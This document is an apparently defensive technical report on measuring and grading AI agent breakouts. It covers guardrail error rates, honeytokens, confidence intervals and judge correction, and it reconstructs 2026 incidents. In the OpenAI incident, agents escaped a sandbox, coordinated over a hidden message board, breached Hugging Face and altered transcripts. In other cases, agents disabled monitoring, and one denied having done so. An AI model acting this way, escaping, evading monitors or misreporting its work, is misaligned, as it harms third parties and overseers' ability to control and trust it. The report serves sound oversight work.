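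To reduce approval fatigue, the decline in users' attention as permission requests pile up, Anthropic built a sandbox in which Claude Code can work without asking. The sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. Experienced users are relying on noticing when something goes wrong, which happens later than refusing a request and is harder to measure.

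Low guardrail precision can also reduce the reviewer's recall, because false alarms cause fatigue. If eleven in every twelve alarms at the invoice company are false, the reviewer may start to dismiss alarms out of habit. The guardrail and reviewer together would then have a lower recall than the 90% the company measured for the guardrail alone.

Auto mode relies on a classifier, so fatigue doesn't affect it. It wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands, so 20 harmless commands have roughly an 8% chance of at least one wrong block if the errors are independent. In the Siren result, agents reached outside 3.7% of the time or less, but they also had clear rules and a reporting tool, so the result doesn't isolate auto mode's effect.

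A honeytoken is a decoy credential that an operator plants among real ones. In *Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026), it is a fake password or access key whose use reveals an intruder. Legitimate work should seldom require the decoy, so the false positive rate should be very low and an alarm is strong evidence that something is wrong. However, an agent legitimately assigned to list every credential on a machine could still trigger an alarm.

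Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) describes using honeytokens (decoys) to detect and stop agents that exceed their scope or leave their sandboxes. Pogorelec's *Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes* (2026) reports that they would have interrupted 93% of escapes in a replay of tests with deliberately weak set-ups. This figure is hypothetical because the decoys weren't present in the recorded runs, so the agents couldn't react to them. The result also depends on the decoys being where agents tend to look.

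Interrupting a breakout doesn't necessarily mean preventing it, either. If the decoy is outside the sandbox, the agent must have crossed the boundary before touching it. If the alarm stops the agent before it uses what it found, the operator should still record a crossing, but one with no use.

A fall in honeytoken alarms over time can be misleading. Gans models an intruder who can spend resources to check whether a credential is genuine. Under some conditions, when checking takes fewer resources, alarms fall but attacks on real credentials do not. The result is theoretical and concerns intruders in general, but it implies that an operator who sees fewer alarms after changing models cannot tell from the alarms alone whether the new agent is better behaved or better at recognising decoys.

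### When stacked guardrails miss the same breakout

Most workflows have several guardrails, and it is tempting to multiply their miss rates. Auto mode misses 17% and honeytokens miss 7%, so the two together would seem to miss about 1.2%. The correct formula is

*P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)*

The last term equals the second guardrail's ordinary miss rate only if the two guardrails fail independently. Without that assumption, the combined miss rate could be anything from 0% to 7%. The calculation is also flawed because the 17% describes overeager actions, while the 7% describes escapes from weak sandboxes.

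Guardrails can fail together simply because some breakouts are harder to see than others. In Cong and colleagues' tests, the step rules missed 13% of the locally visible risks and a keyword filter missed 50%. Both missed all the state-dependent ones. Suppose that a company's breakouts are half of each kind:

| | Locally visible | State-dependent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step rules miss | 13% | 100% | 56.5% |
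| Keyword filter misses | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Both miss, if independent within each kind | 6.5% | 100% | 53% |

The actual rate is 53%, barely better than with the step rules alone and higher than the 42% predicted by multiplying the overall rates. Llama Guard 3 also missed every state-dependent case, so adding it as a third layer could not bring the rate below 50%.

False alarms also add up across guardrails. Suppose the invoice company adds a second guardrail with the same 90% recall and 1% false positive rate, and the two guardrails' errors are independent. If an alarm from either one stops the run, the company would miss only 0.1 breakouts a month but have nearly 200 false alarms. If both must raise an alarm, it would have about one false alarm a month but miss roughly two breakouts. Either arrangement might be sensible, depending on whether a missed breakout or a stopped payment does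 more harm.

An evaluator can measure how much the guardrails' misses overlap by testing every guardrail on the same unsafe runs in a sealed environment, with blocking switched off, and recording which runs each one misses. The share that all of them miss is their combined miss rate for that set, which can't be calculated from tests of each guardrail on its own benchmark.

Layers are most likely to fail together when they depend on the same evidence or the same model. In Anthropic's February exercise, the defences in and around the model all depended on the user's apparent intent. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped write the scenarios, ran the guardrails and judged the results, so the guardrails and the judge could have missed the same errors. For the invoice company, a classifier that reads messages, a ledger that adds up payments and a network limit that blocks unknown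 addresses would be less likely to fail together than three classifiers reading the same text.

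## Estimating rare events and comparing results

In the invoice company's month of records, 2 of 10,000 runs contained a crossing. With the same agents and guardrails, the next month might have none or five. Comparing such a rate with the previous month's, or with another model's, first requires knowing how much it could vary by chance alone.

### The Wilson interval

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions of a test, would capture the true rate about 95% of the time. The simplest version takes the observed rate *p̂* from *n* runs and goes 1.96 standard errors either way, where the standard error is √[*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*]. It breaks down for rare events. For 2 in 10,000 its lower limit is below zero, and for 0 in 10,000 it has no width at all. The Wilson interval, which Marchand and colleagues and Kachuee and colleagues both use, avoids these problems:

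*(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√[p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²]) ÷ (1 + z²/n)*

Here *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The company found crossings in 2 of 10,000 runs, which gives an interval of 0.005% to 0.073%, or between about half a run and seven runs with a crossing each month. If five runs had a crossing next month, that would be little reason to think the agents had got worse.

The same formula can be applied to AISI's study of cheating in hacking tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates, each from 475 runs:

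| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11.3–17.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 9.9–15.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 8.8–14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 6.8–12.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 5.7–10.6% |

The highest and lowest intervals don't overlap, and those two models differ by 6.3 percentage points, with an interval of 2.4 to 10.3. However, overlapping intervals don't rule out a difference. The intervals for GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos Preview overlap slightly, but the interval for their difference is 1.0 to 8.7 points, which excludes zero. It is therefore better to calculate the interval for the difference directly.

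Five models make ten pairs, and the widest gap, if chosen after seeing the results, tends to be exaggerated by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models had the same true rate) by the number of comparisons. This raises the p-value from 0.002 to 0.02 for GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, and from 0.014 to 0.14 for GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos Preview. After the correction, most researchers would still accept the first result as evidence of a difference, but not the second.

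The data support the claim that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat more often than Mythos Preview in these tests, but not a ranking of all five models. Even that comparison assumes that the runs were independent and that AISI's monitor missed a similar share of each model's cheating. The monitor may have missed more cheating by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, because it reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, and AISI did not have full access to those two models' reasoning.

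### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose the invoice company tests its workflow on 300 invoices and finds no breakout. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a record this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

For 300 runs the limit is 1%, which at 10,000 runs a month would mean 100 breakouts. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, and even that allows 10 breakouts a month. To show that it has fewer than one a month, the company would need 30,000 clean runs, or three months of its entire volume. (This is a one-sided limit. The two-sided Wilson interval for 0 in 300 reaches 1.3%, so a report should state which it uses.)

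If one of the 3,000 runs contains a breakout, the upper limit rises to about 0.16%, and the company would need roughly 4,700 runs in total, with only that one breakout, to get back below 0.1%. The company also has to fix the number of runs beforehand, because a team that keeps testing until it gets 3,000 consecutive runs without a breakout will eventually get them, whatever the true rate.

A published result of zero successful attacks is easier to interpret when it includes the number of tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which gives an upper limit of 2.3% on the attack success rate in similar scenarios. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined several developers' reports of zero or near-zero results and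 found that the counts often can't be used to calculate such a limit. One developer's result came from repeated runs of a single task. Another developer counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded, depending on the challenge's complexity. A "0%" reported without a count may also be a small rate rounded down.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should shift someone's belief. The odds of the worse of two candidate rates are multiplied by

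*[(1 − worse rate) ÷ (1 − better rate)]^n*

Observing 300 clean runs multiplies the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by 0.22, cutting them to less than a quarter. For 0.1% against 0.05%, the factor is 0.86, so the odds barely change. Kaur proposes a more discriminating test rather than a longer one. If a procedure would get a bad result from 90% of risky systems and 10% of acceptable ones, one clean result from it provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts in a benchmark that has to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%. Those rates are illustrative, and evaluators seldom know them for a real procedure, but the comparison is a good reason to spend the budget on harder scenarios before adding more runs.

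Even a very large number of attempts can test only a narrow range of conditions. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people emailed an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to make it reveal a secret, and nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. The formula gives an upper limit of 0.05% on the success rate per attempt, but this limit doesn't apply to other uses of the model because every attempt targeted the same agent with the same instructions. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed, while 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards.

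### Repeated attempts

If one attack succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attacks all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

*1 − (1 − p)^k*

With *p* = 0.1% and *k* = 100, this gives 9.5%. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7 are roughly 0.1% for one attempt and 5–6% after 100.

The formula assumes that every scenario is equally vulnerable. Suppose instead that all the risk lies in a tenth of the scenarios, where each attempt has a 1% chance, and that the rest are immune. The average for one attempt is still 0.1%, but after 100 attempts the success rate is

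*0.1 × (1 − 0.99^100) = 6.3%*

Later attempts on a vulnerable scenario add less because an earlier one may already have succeeded, and attempts on an immune scenario never succeed. If the risk were confined to a twentieth of the scenarios, at 2% each, the result would be 4.3%. The observed 5–6% lies between these two cases, which suggests, but does not establish, that a small minority of scenarios carries the risk.

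However, rounding alone could explain the gap. "Roughly 0.1%" might be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, and if all scenarios were equally vulnerable, those rates would give 4.9% and 13.9% after 100 attempts. The attacks were also adaptive, and an attacker who learns from failure should do better than the formula predicts, which would hide some of the effect of concentrated risk. The Opus 4.7 figures are compatible with concentrated risk but can't establish it.

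An older model gives much clearer evidence. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates on a Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after 10 and 63% after 100. The formula, which assumes independent attempts, predicts 38% after 10 and 99% after 100, and rounding can't explain the difference. Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern in the graphical interface. Attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt, but an independent 17.8% chance on each attempt would have made success practically certain. Some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others, or the later attempts must have repeated earlier failures. An operator can find out which by publishing or requesting results for each scenario, and can then fix any that account for most of the risk.

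Failed attempts can also leave the agent closer to its goal. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous task with several milestones that an agent must pass in order. Evaluators often start the agent from a prepared state before each milestone, because complete successes are too rare to measure. Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent fails all ten trials at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, an evaluator can claim with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the evaluator can make that claim for only 10 attempts. An evaluator therefore has to know what a failed attempt erases, such as files, credentials or notes, before using a record with no successes to make claims about a long campaign.

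### Correcting for an imperfect judge

When there are thousands of trajectories, a language model usually decides which of them contain a breakout. Statisticians call the judge's recall its sensitivity, and its specificity is one minus its false positive rate. The runs it flags are a mixture of real breakouts and false alarms:

*flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)*

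As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, solving this for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

*true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

If a judge flags 5% of runs and has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the corrected breakout rate is 0.03 ÷ 0.78, or 3.8%. In 10,000 runs, that means 385 breakouts, of which the judge catches 308 and misses 77. It also wrongly flags 192 clean runs, for a total of 500 flags.

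The 3.8% looks more precise than it is, because sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a limited set of human-labelled runs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that includes this uncertainty. If the 5% came from 1,000 runs and the judge was tested on 100 labelled breakouts and 100 labelled clean runs, the formula gives a range from 0% to 7.3%. Labelling 1,000 clean runs instead of 100 narrows it to 1.9–6.1%. When breakouts are rare, a small error in specificity affects nearly every run, so labelling more clean runs usually helps more than labelling more breakouts.

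The correction is nearly useless for very rare breakouts. The invoice company's guardrail, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, flags 1.09% of runs when the true breakout rate is 0.1%. If the false positive rate were actually 1.1%, the guardrail would flag 1.19% of runs, and a company still assuming 1% would estimate a breakout rate of 0.21%, more than double the true rate. If the flagged rate is lower than the assumed false positive rate, the estimate is negative, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) calls meaningless. The company would do better to have people check all 109 flagged runs to remove the false alarms, and then estimate the misses separately.

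*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies a weak judge as another source of instability. With 40% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the correction divides by 0.2, so a one-point error in the flagged rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate. The paper also notes that using one set of labels for several models assumes the judge makes the same errors on all of them. That assumption might fail for a model that explains its actions persuasively.

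Sensitivity is the harder of the two error rates to measure, because someone must first find breakouts independently of the judge. AISI tested its monitor on cheating that people had already identified, as most evaluators would. But people tend to find the obvious cases, which are probably easier for a monitor to catch too. Suppose the judge in the example catches 80% of obvious breakouts but only 20% of subtle ones, and half of all breakouts are subtle. Its true sensitivity is then 50%, and the corrected rate should be 0.03 ÷ 0.48, or 6.3%, instead of 3.8%. The formula can't correct for breakouts that neither people nor the judge can recognise.

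*Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge had a recall of only about 0.2 on customer-transaction agents in live use. In the main batch, the judge flagged nothing, so there were no flags to correct. Zero flags from such a judge are also much weaker evidence of a low breakout rate than zero flags from a perfect one. If the invoice company's judge caught 20% of breakouts and flagged none of 300 runs, the upper limit on the true rate would be about 5%, or 500 breakouts a month, assuming the 20% was measured accurately.

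The best way to check for missed breakouts is to review a random sample of the runs that the judge passed. In the example with 500 flags, 9,500 runs remain. If reviewers read a random 300 of them and find no breakouts, the upper limit on missed breakouts is about 95 by the 3/*n* rule. That limit is high, but it doesn't depend on the judge's sensitivity, only on whether the reviewers can recognise a breakout.

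### Many runs of few scenarios

Every formula above treats runs as independent, but repeated runs of one scenario aren't independent because they share whatever makes it easy or hard. Statisticians call such a group of runs a cluster. In the extreme case where an agent always fails one scenario and always passes another, repeating either scenario adds no information after the first run.

Claude Opus 4.5's result at level 3 of SandboxEscapeBench was nearly that extreme, since it escaped almost every time on three tasks and never on the other four. Marchand and colleagues pooled the 35 runs and published a Wilson interval of 0.26 to 0.56. Calculating from the seven task averages gives very different ranges, depending on the question:

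| Question | What could have come out differently | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the agent escape on these seven tasks? | Only the repeated runs | 0.34–0.46 |
| Published interval | 35 runs treated as independent | 0.26–0.56 |
| How often would it escape on similar tasks? | The choice of tasks as well | 0.03–0.77 |

The last interval is probably still too narrow, because seven tasks are too few for the approximation behind it. Operators usually want an answer to the last question, since their own sandbox isn't one of the seven.

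*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends a statistical model that estimates task difficulty and agent ability together. The method can give narrower intervals than simple averages but requires more assumptions about the data. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, distinguishes performance on a fixed benchmark from performance on the wider population of similar items, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population.

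Clustering isn't a minor adjustment in ordinary benchmarks either. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for questions that shared a passage made the standard error three times as large. A rough version of the adjustment divides the number of runs by an inflation factor:

*effective runs = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]*

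Here *m* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* is the intraclass correlation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes *ρ* as the share of total variation that comes from differences between tasks rather than from an agent's inconsistency on the same task.

AISI's comparison may need this adjustment, since The Next Web doesn't report how many tasks the 475 runs covered. If there were 95 tasks with five runs each and *ρ* were 0.5, the 475 runs would be equivalent to about 158 independent ones. The intervals for GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview would widen to 9.5–20.4% and 4.5–13.0%, and the interval for the difference would run from −0.5 to 13.2 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

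A paired comparison can recover some of the lost precision. When two models attempt the same tasks, Miller recommends comparing them task by task, which removes the variation that comes from some tasks being more tempting for everyone:

*SE of difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation)*

SE is the standard error of each model's rate. If the two models' rates across tasks had a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the difference would shrink to 1.4–11.2 points and exclude zero again. Whether the widest gap in AISI's data is distinguishable from zero therefore depends on details missing from a table of five percentages. Publishing the result of every run, labelled by task, would let readers calculate the interval themselves. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that does this from a table of per-run results.

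The same caution applies when a test finds no false positives. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an evaluation method produced none on 20 components, which puts an upper limit of 13.9% on the false positive rate. Dividing the same data into 54 smaller units also gave no false positives and lowered the limit to 5.4%. The paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components and treats the finer count as descriptive, which is the cautious choice when the smaller units overlap.

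Pooling runs from different tasks can also make a monitor look better than it is. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tested whether the start of a run predicts failure. After two turns, a predictor ranked a failed run above a successful one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among runs of the same task, the figure fell to 52%. The predictor had mostly learned which tasks were hard. A breakout monitor could likewise score well by flagging every run of a risky task, without helping to decide which of those runs to stop.

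### From test scenarios to live work

A confidence interval describes runs drawn in the same way as the test runs. Live work may differ in its mix of tasks, and a small change in that mix can matter more than all the sampling error. Suppose that 10 of the invoice company's 10,000 monthly invoices are unusual in some way that gives each a 5% chance of a breakout, while each of the others has a chance of one in a million. If *pᵢ* is the risk on run *i*, the chance of at least one breakout in the month is

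*1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)*

This comes to 41%, nearly all of it from the 10 unusual invoices. A random sample of 300 invoices has a 74% chance of missing all 10. The company would then be testing only invoices with almost no risk, and its clean result, though accurate for those invoices, would understate the risk for the month.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict rare bad outputs in deployment from smaller tests. They estimate each prompt's probability of producing a bad output, which is informative even when every observed output is harmless. They then fit a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set to describe how the extremes grow with the number of prompts, and extend it to the number expected in deployment. When they used 900 prompts to forecast misuse across 90,000, the predicted risk was within a factor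 of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

Accuracy to within a factor of ten is enough to tell whether to expect one breakout a year or one a day, but not to compare two similar models. The fit depends on ten data points, and the models were Claude 3 and 3.5 versions that Anthropic has since replaced. In most of the experiments, the probabilities also came directly from the model's predictions for a particular piece of text. An agent's breakout doesn't correspond to a single text, so an evaluator would have to run each scenario many times, which would take much more compute.

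The forecasts also assume that test prompts and live prompts come from the same distribution. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues need a similar condition, the transport assumption, which requires that the agent be no more likely to succeed at any point in a live run than it was in the test, whatever has happened earlier in the run. Limiting the average success rate isn't enough. Suppose a campaign has two milestones. In 1% of campaigns the agent has something that gets it past both, such as a leaked credential, and in the rest it always fails. Testing each milestone from a fresh start shows a 1% success rate, and treating the two as independent suggests a 0.01% chance of passing both. The real chance is 1%, a hundred times higher. Clean test runs can't check the transport assumption, however many there are, because they don't show how the agent performs in live runs.

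Evidence about how well agent tests transfer is still thin. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to a draft NIST framework, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models and says that its preliminary findings fit a growing number of field reports in which agents did worse in deployment than on benchmarks. An operator can narrow the gap by drawing test cases at random from its own recent work, adding rare kinds of case on purpose, and weighting each kind by how often it occurs:

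*live rate ≈ Σ (share of live runs of each kind × breakout rate for that kind)*

If half the test cases are routine invoices with a 0.1% breakout rate and half are vague email requests with a 5% rate, the test average is 2.6%. If vague requests make up only 2% of live work, the estimate weighted by live work is 0.2%. This estimate leaves out any kind of case that nobody thought to test, and it applies only to the agents, permissions and guardrails that the company tested. If the company replaces the model behind its payment agent, the results of the 3,000 clean runs do not apply to the new workflow.

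## Finding and grading breakouts in live systems

Test results stop applying once a workflow changes, so operators also have to look for breakouts in the records of live work. When they find one, they need to know how long it lasted, how far it reached and whether they can trust the logs. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each published a detailed account of at least one breakout in 2026. Most of these breakouts began in tests, but they were unplanned and the agents acted on real systems, so finding them posed much the same problems as in live work.

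### Seven indicators

| Indicator | What to record |
|---|---|
| Time to detect | Time from the first crossing until a responsible person or system recognises it |
| Time to contain | Time from recognition until the agents can no longer cross the boundary or use what they obtained |
| Agents involved | How many agents crossed, and how many could have |
| Systems and credentials reached | Each system, account and secret, and whether agents found, read or used it |
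| Reversibility | Which effects the operator can undo, which only the victim can undo, and which are permanent |
| Tampering with monitoring | Attempts to alter logs, alerts or monitors, and whether they worked |
| Accuracy of the agent's account | Whether the agent's report matches independent records, and what it leaves out |

An operator can fill in the last two rows only if it has kept the right records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what developers and deployers should keep for investigators and discusses how tool use and written reasoning can help explain an incident.

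### When did OpenAI detect its breakout?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, in an environment that it had tried to cut off from the internet. It had switched off some product safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents used an internal service for software packages to exchange messages and reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

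| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write a file to the package service, the first known case |
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service. Around the same time, an internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the evaluation and let the run continue |
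| 5 July | After the service fails, OpenAI opens a security incident and takes the service offline |
| 7–8 July | Hacking evaluations resume, and agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |

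If the first crossing was the internet access on 26 May, the time to detection could be close to zero (counting to the late-May sighting), 32 days (to the June alert) or 40 days (to the July incident). Counting only from the break-in at Hugging Face, it was about eight days to the alert on 19 July and nine to the discovery of what had happened.

The choice depends on whether a sighting counts when nobody acts on it. Counting the late-May sighting would make OpenAI's detection look excellent even though the agents carried on for more than five weeks, but ignoring it would suggest that OpenAI lacked information it already had. OpenAI says that even on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. However, the on-call staff were responsible for handling alerts, and by 27 June they had traced the activity to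 agents using the service as a message board, so the best single answer is probably 32 days.

The 40 days divide usefully into three intervals. The first sighting came almost at once, the first known decision by on-call staff came about a month later, and effective action took another eight days. A better monitor could shorten only the first interval. The other two depend on who hears about a sighting and what they must do next.

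OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads models' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the June alert also reached people, and they let the run continue. A new rule addresses this more directly. On-call teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

### Containment that didn't last

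On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 secrets from a store of company credentials. One agent completed its assigned hacking exercise three minutes before the shutdown began.

Containment took much longer by other definitions. About 13 hours after the alert, OpenAI deleted an administrator account that an agent had created. By 23 July it had shut down all known workloads running the family of models involved, and on 29 July it found and stopped one more version. A "time to contain" reported without a definition could therefore be anything from about six hours to ten days.

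In its response on 5 July, OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. This seemed to work at the time, but agents reached the internet again about 52 hours after the incident opened. A time to contain should therefore stay provisional until the operator has restarted the work and watched for a recurrence.

The attack on Hugging Face had ended before OpenAI recognised it. According to METR, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

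The other organisations' times varied widely:

| Incident | First crossing | Recognition | Time to detect | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | 19–20 July | 8–9 days | Hugging Face cut off access |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April for the earliest | 24 July | Up to about three months | The runs finished |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | About seven months | The run finished |
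| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | Up to about three days | AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert |

Operators can't count on affected organisations to detect a breakout. By the end of July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the first three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity. AISI learned of its incident when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. It had no dedicated monitor watching the evaluation as it ran, and is now adding one.

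### How far the breakout spread

METR, an independent evaluator, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

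The attack involved 58% of the agents on the board. Among the 533 agents that had been there for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% joined. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so if there were at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% of them took part. That last figure is the best guide to how often an agent in this evaluation attacked Hugging Face. The 90% figure is the best guide to how often agents did so once they had joined a group that was already cheating.

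The 700 agents' breakouts were connected. The agents shared credentials and techniques, and some assigned work to others. One agent made itself a coordinator and sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had taken on work traceable to it. An operator should record this as one incident with 700 participants, because a count of 700 incidents would suggest that breakouts kept happening for unrelated reasons.

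These numbers are approximate. METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to read the transcripts. Its investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so it excluded the earlier activity during training and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

OpenAI reports that agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into a customer's workspace at Modal, a cloud computing company, and used another person's account at an organisation OpenAI doesn't name. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

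A single count of credentials can combine very different events. Agents found some credentials that strangers had already exposed on the internet, took others from Hugging Face, and read the 956 secrets inside OpenAI. The owner has to replace a secret that an agent has read, even if the agent never used it. A report should therefore give separate numbers for credentials found, read and used.

Some of the effects were reversible. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding the affected systems, while Hugging Face replaced its credentials. Neither company can undo the copying of private code and data. The same problem arose in Anthropic's Opus 4.7 incident, where the model copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Only the victim would know whether the deleted records were backed up, so the operator shouldn't be the only one to grade reversibility.

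### Can investigators trust the record?

At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed clear intent to tamper with their transcripts, and looser criteria gave estimates of around 50%. Far fewer succeeded, but in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, the recorded tool calls or results didn't match what had run. METR saw only small tests of such tampering, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the benchmark's automated scorer rather than people. The 7% is probably too low because METR's search missed some examples its researchers knew about.

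OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. But METR found altered results in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than those transcripts, but neither report establishes whether they do. An investigator should identify records the agents couldn't alter and check the transcripts against them.

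In their reasoning, the agents wrote unusually openly about cheating and deceiving the scorer, which helped OpenAI and METR reconstruct events. The two organisations still describe the motive differently. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened monitoring during ordinary engineering work. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol that was collecting staff feedback from the company's chat system. A researcher had told it not to post messages there. The agent first decided that this rule didn't cover safety alerts, then reversed that decision and had a sub-agent stop the alerts from reaching anyone. It told the researcher only that no messages had been sent.

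The other agent, running GPT-6 Astra, removed a monitor while moving some software, although another agent had told it never to disable monitoring. It reported that the work was finished. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said it hadn't.

The Sol agent's report was true but incomplete, so a yes-or-no field for accuracy would group it with honest reports. Investigators should instead list the crossings and record whether the agent disclosed each one unprompted, disclosed it when asked, left it out or denied it.

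The Astra case is clearly a breakout, because the agent had an explicit limit and OpenAI already required an automated reviewer meant to block such changes. The Sol case is less certain because the instruction about messages was ambiguous, though the agent's first reading suggests that it could tell the difference.

Disabled monitoring also distorts the other indicators. In the Sol case, the monitor kept recording problems, so a later audit could find them, but nobody received an alert. In other cases, agents launched new deployments without any monitor. Breakouts in those deployments would take longer to detect, and an operator that counts alerts would see an apparent improvement. One simple precaution is to send a harmless test alert regularly and check that a person receives it.

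### How much an audit misses

An audit searches old records for breakouts that nobody noticed at the time. Its recall is the number of breakouts that it finds divided by the number in all the records:

*audit recall = share of breakouts in the transcripts searched × share of those that the search recognises*

Anthropic's first audit, of about 141,000 runs, found three of the four incidents now known and six of the seven runs involved, a recall of 75% by incident or 86% by run. It missed the incident with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 because it left out a set of runs with internet access, which the company discovered in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The loss came entirely from the first factor in the formula, so a more accurate judge would not have found the incident without those transcripts.

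Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic says a first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million of them (1.9%) to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding four out of four is weaker evidence of high recall than it sounds. A search with a recall of only 47% would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴). Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the search, so they may have been easier to find than an unfamiliar one. Since the first stage looked for internet access, it could miss a breakout that stayed inside the company's systems, such as an agent disabling a monitor.

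A random check of the rejected transcripts would help very little with events this rare. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 of the 472 million that the first stage rejected and found no breakouts. By the 3/*n* rule, the upper limit would be 0.1%, or about 472,000 missed transcripts. Lowering that limit to ten missed transcripts would mean reading more than 100 million.

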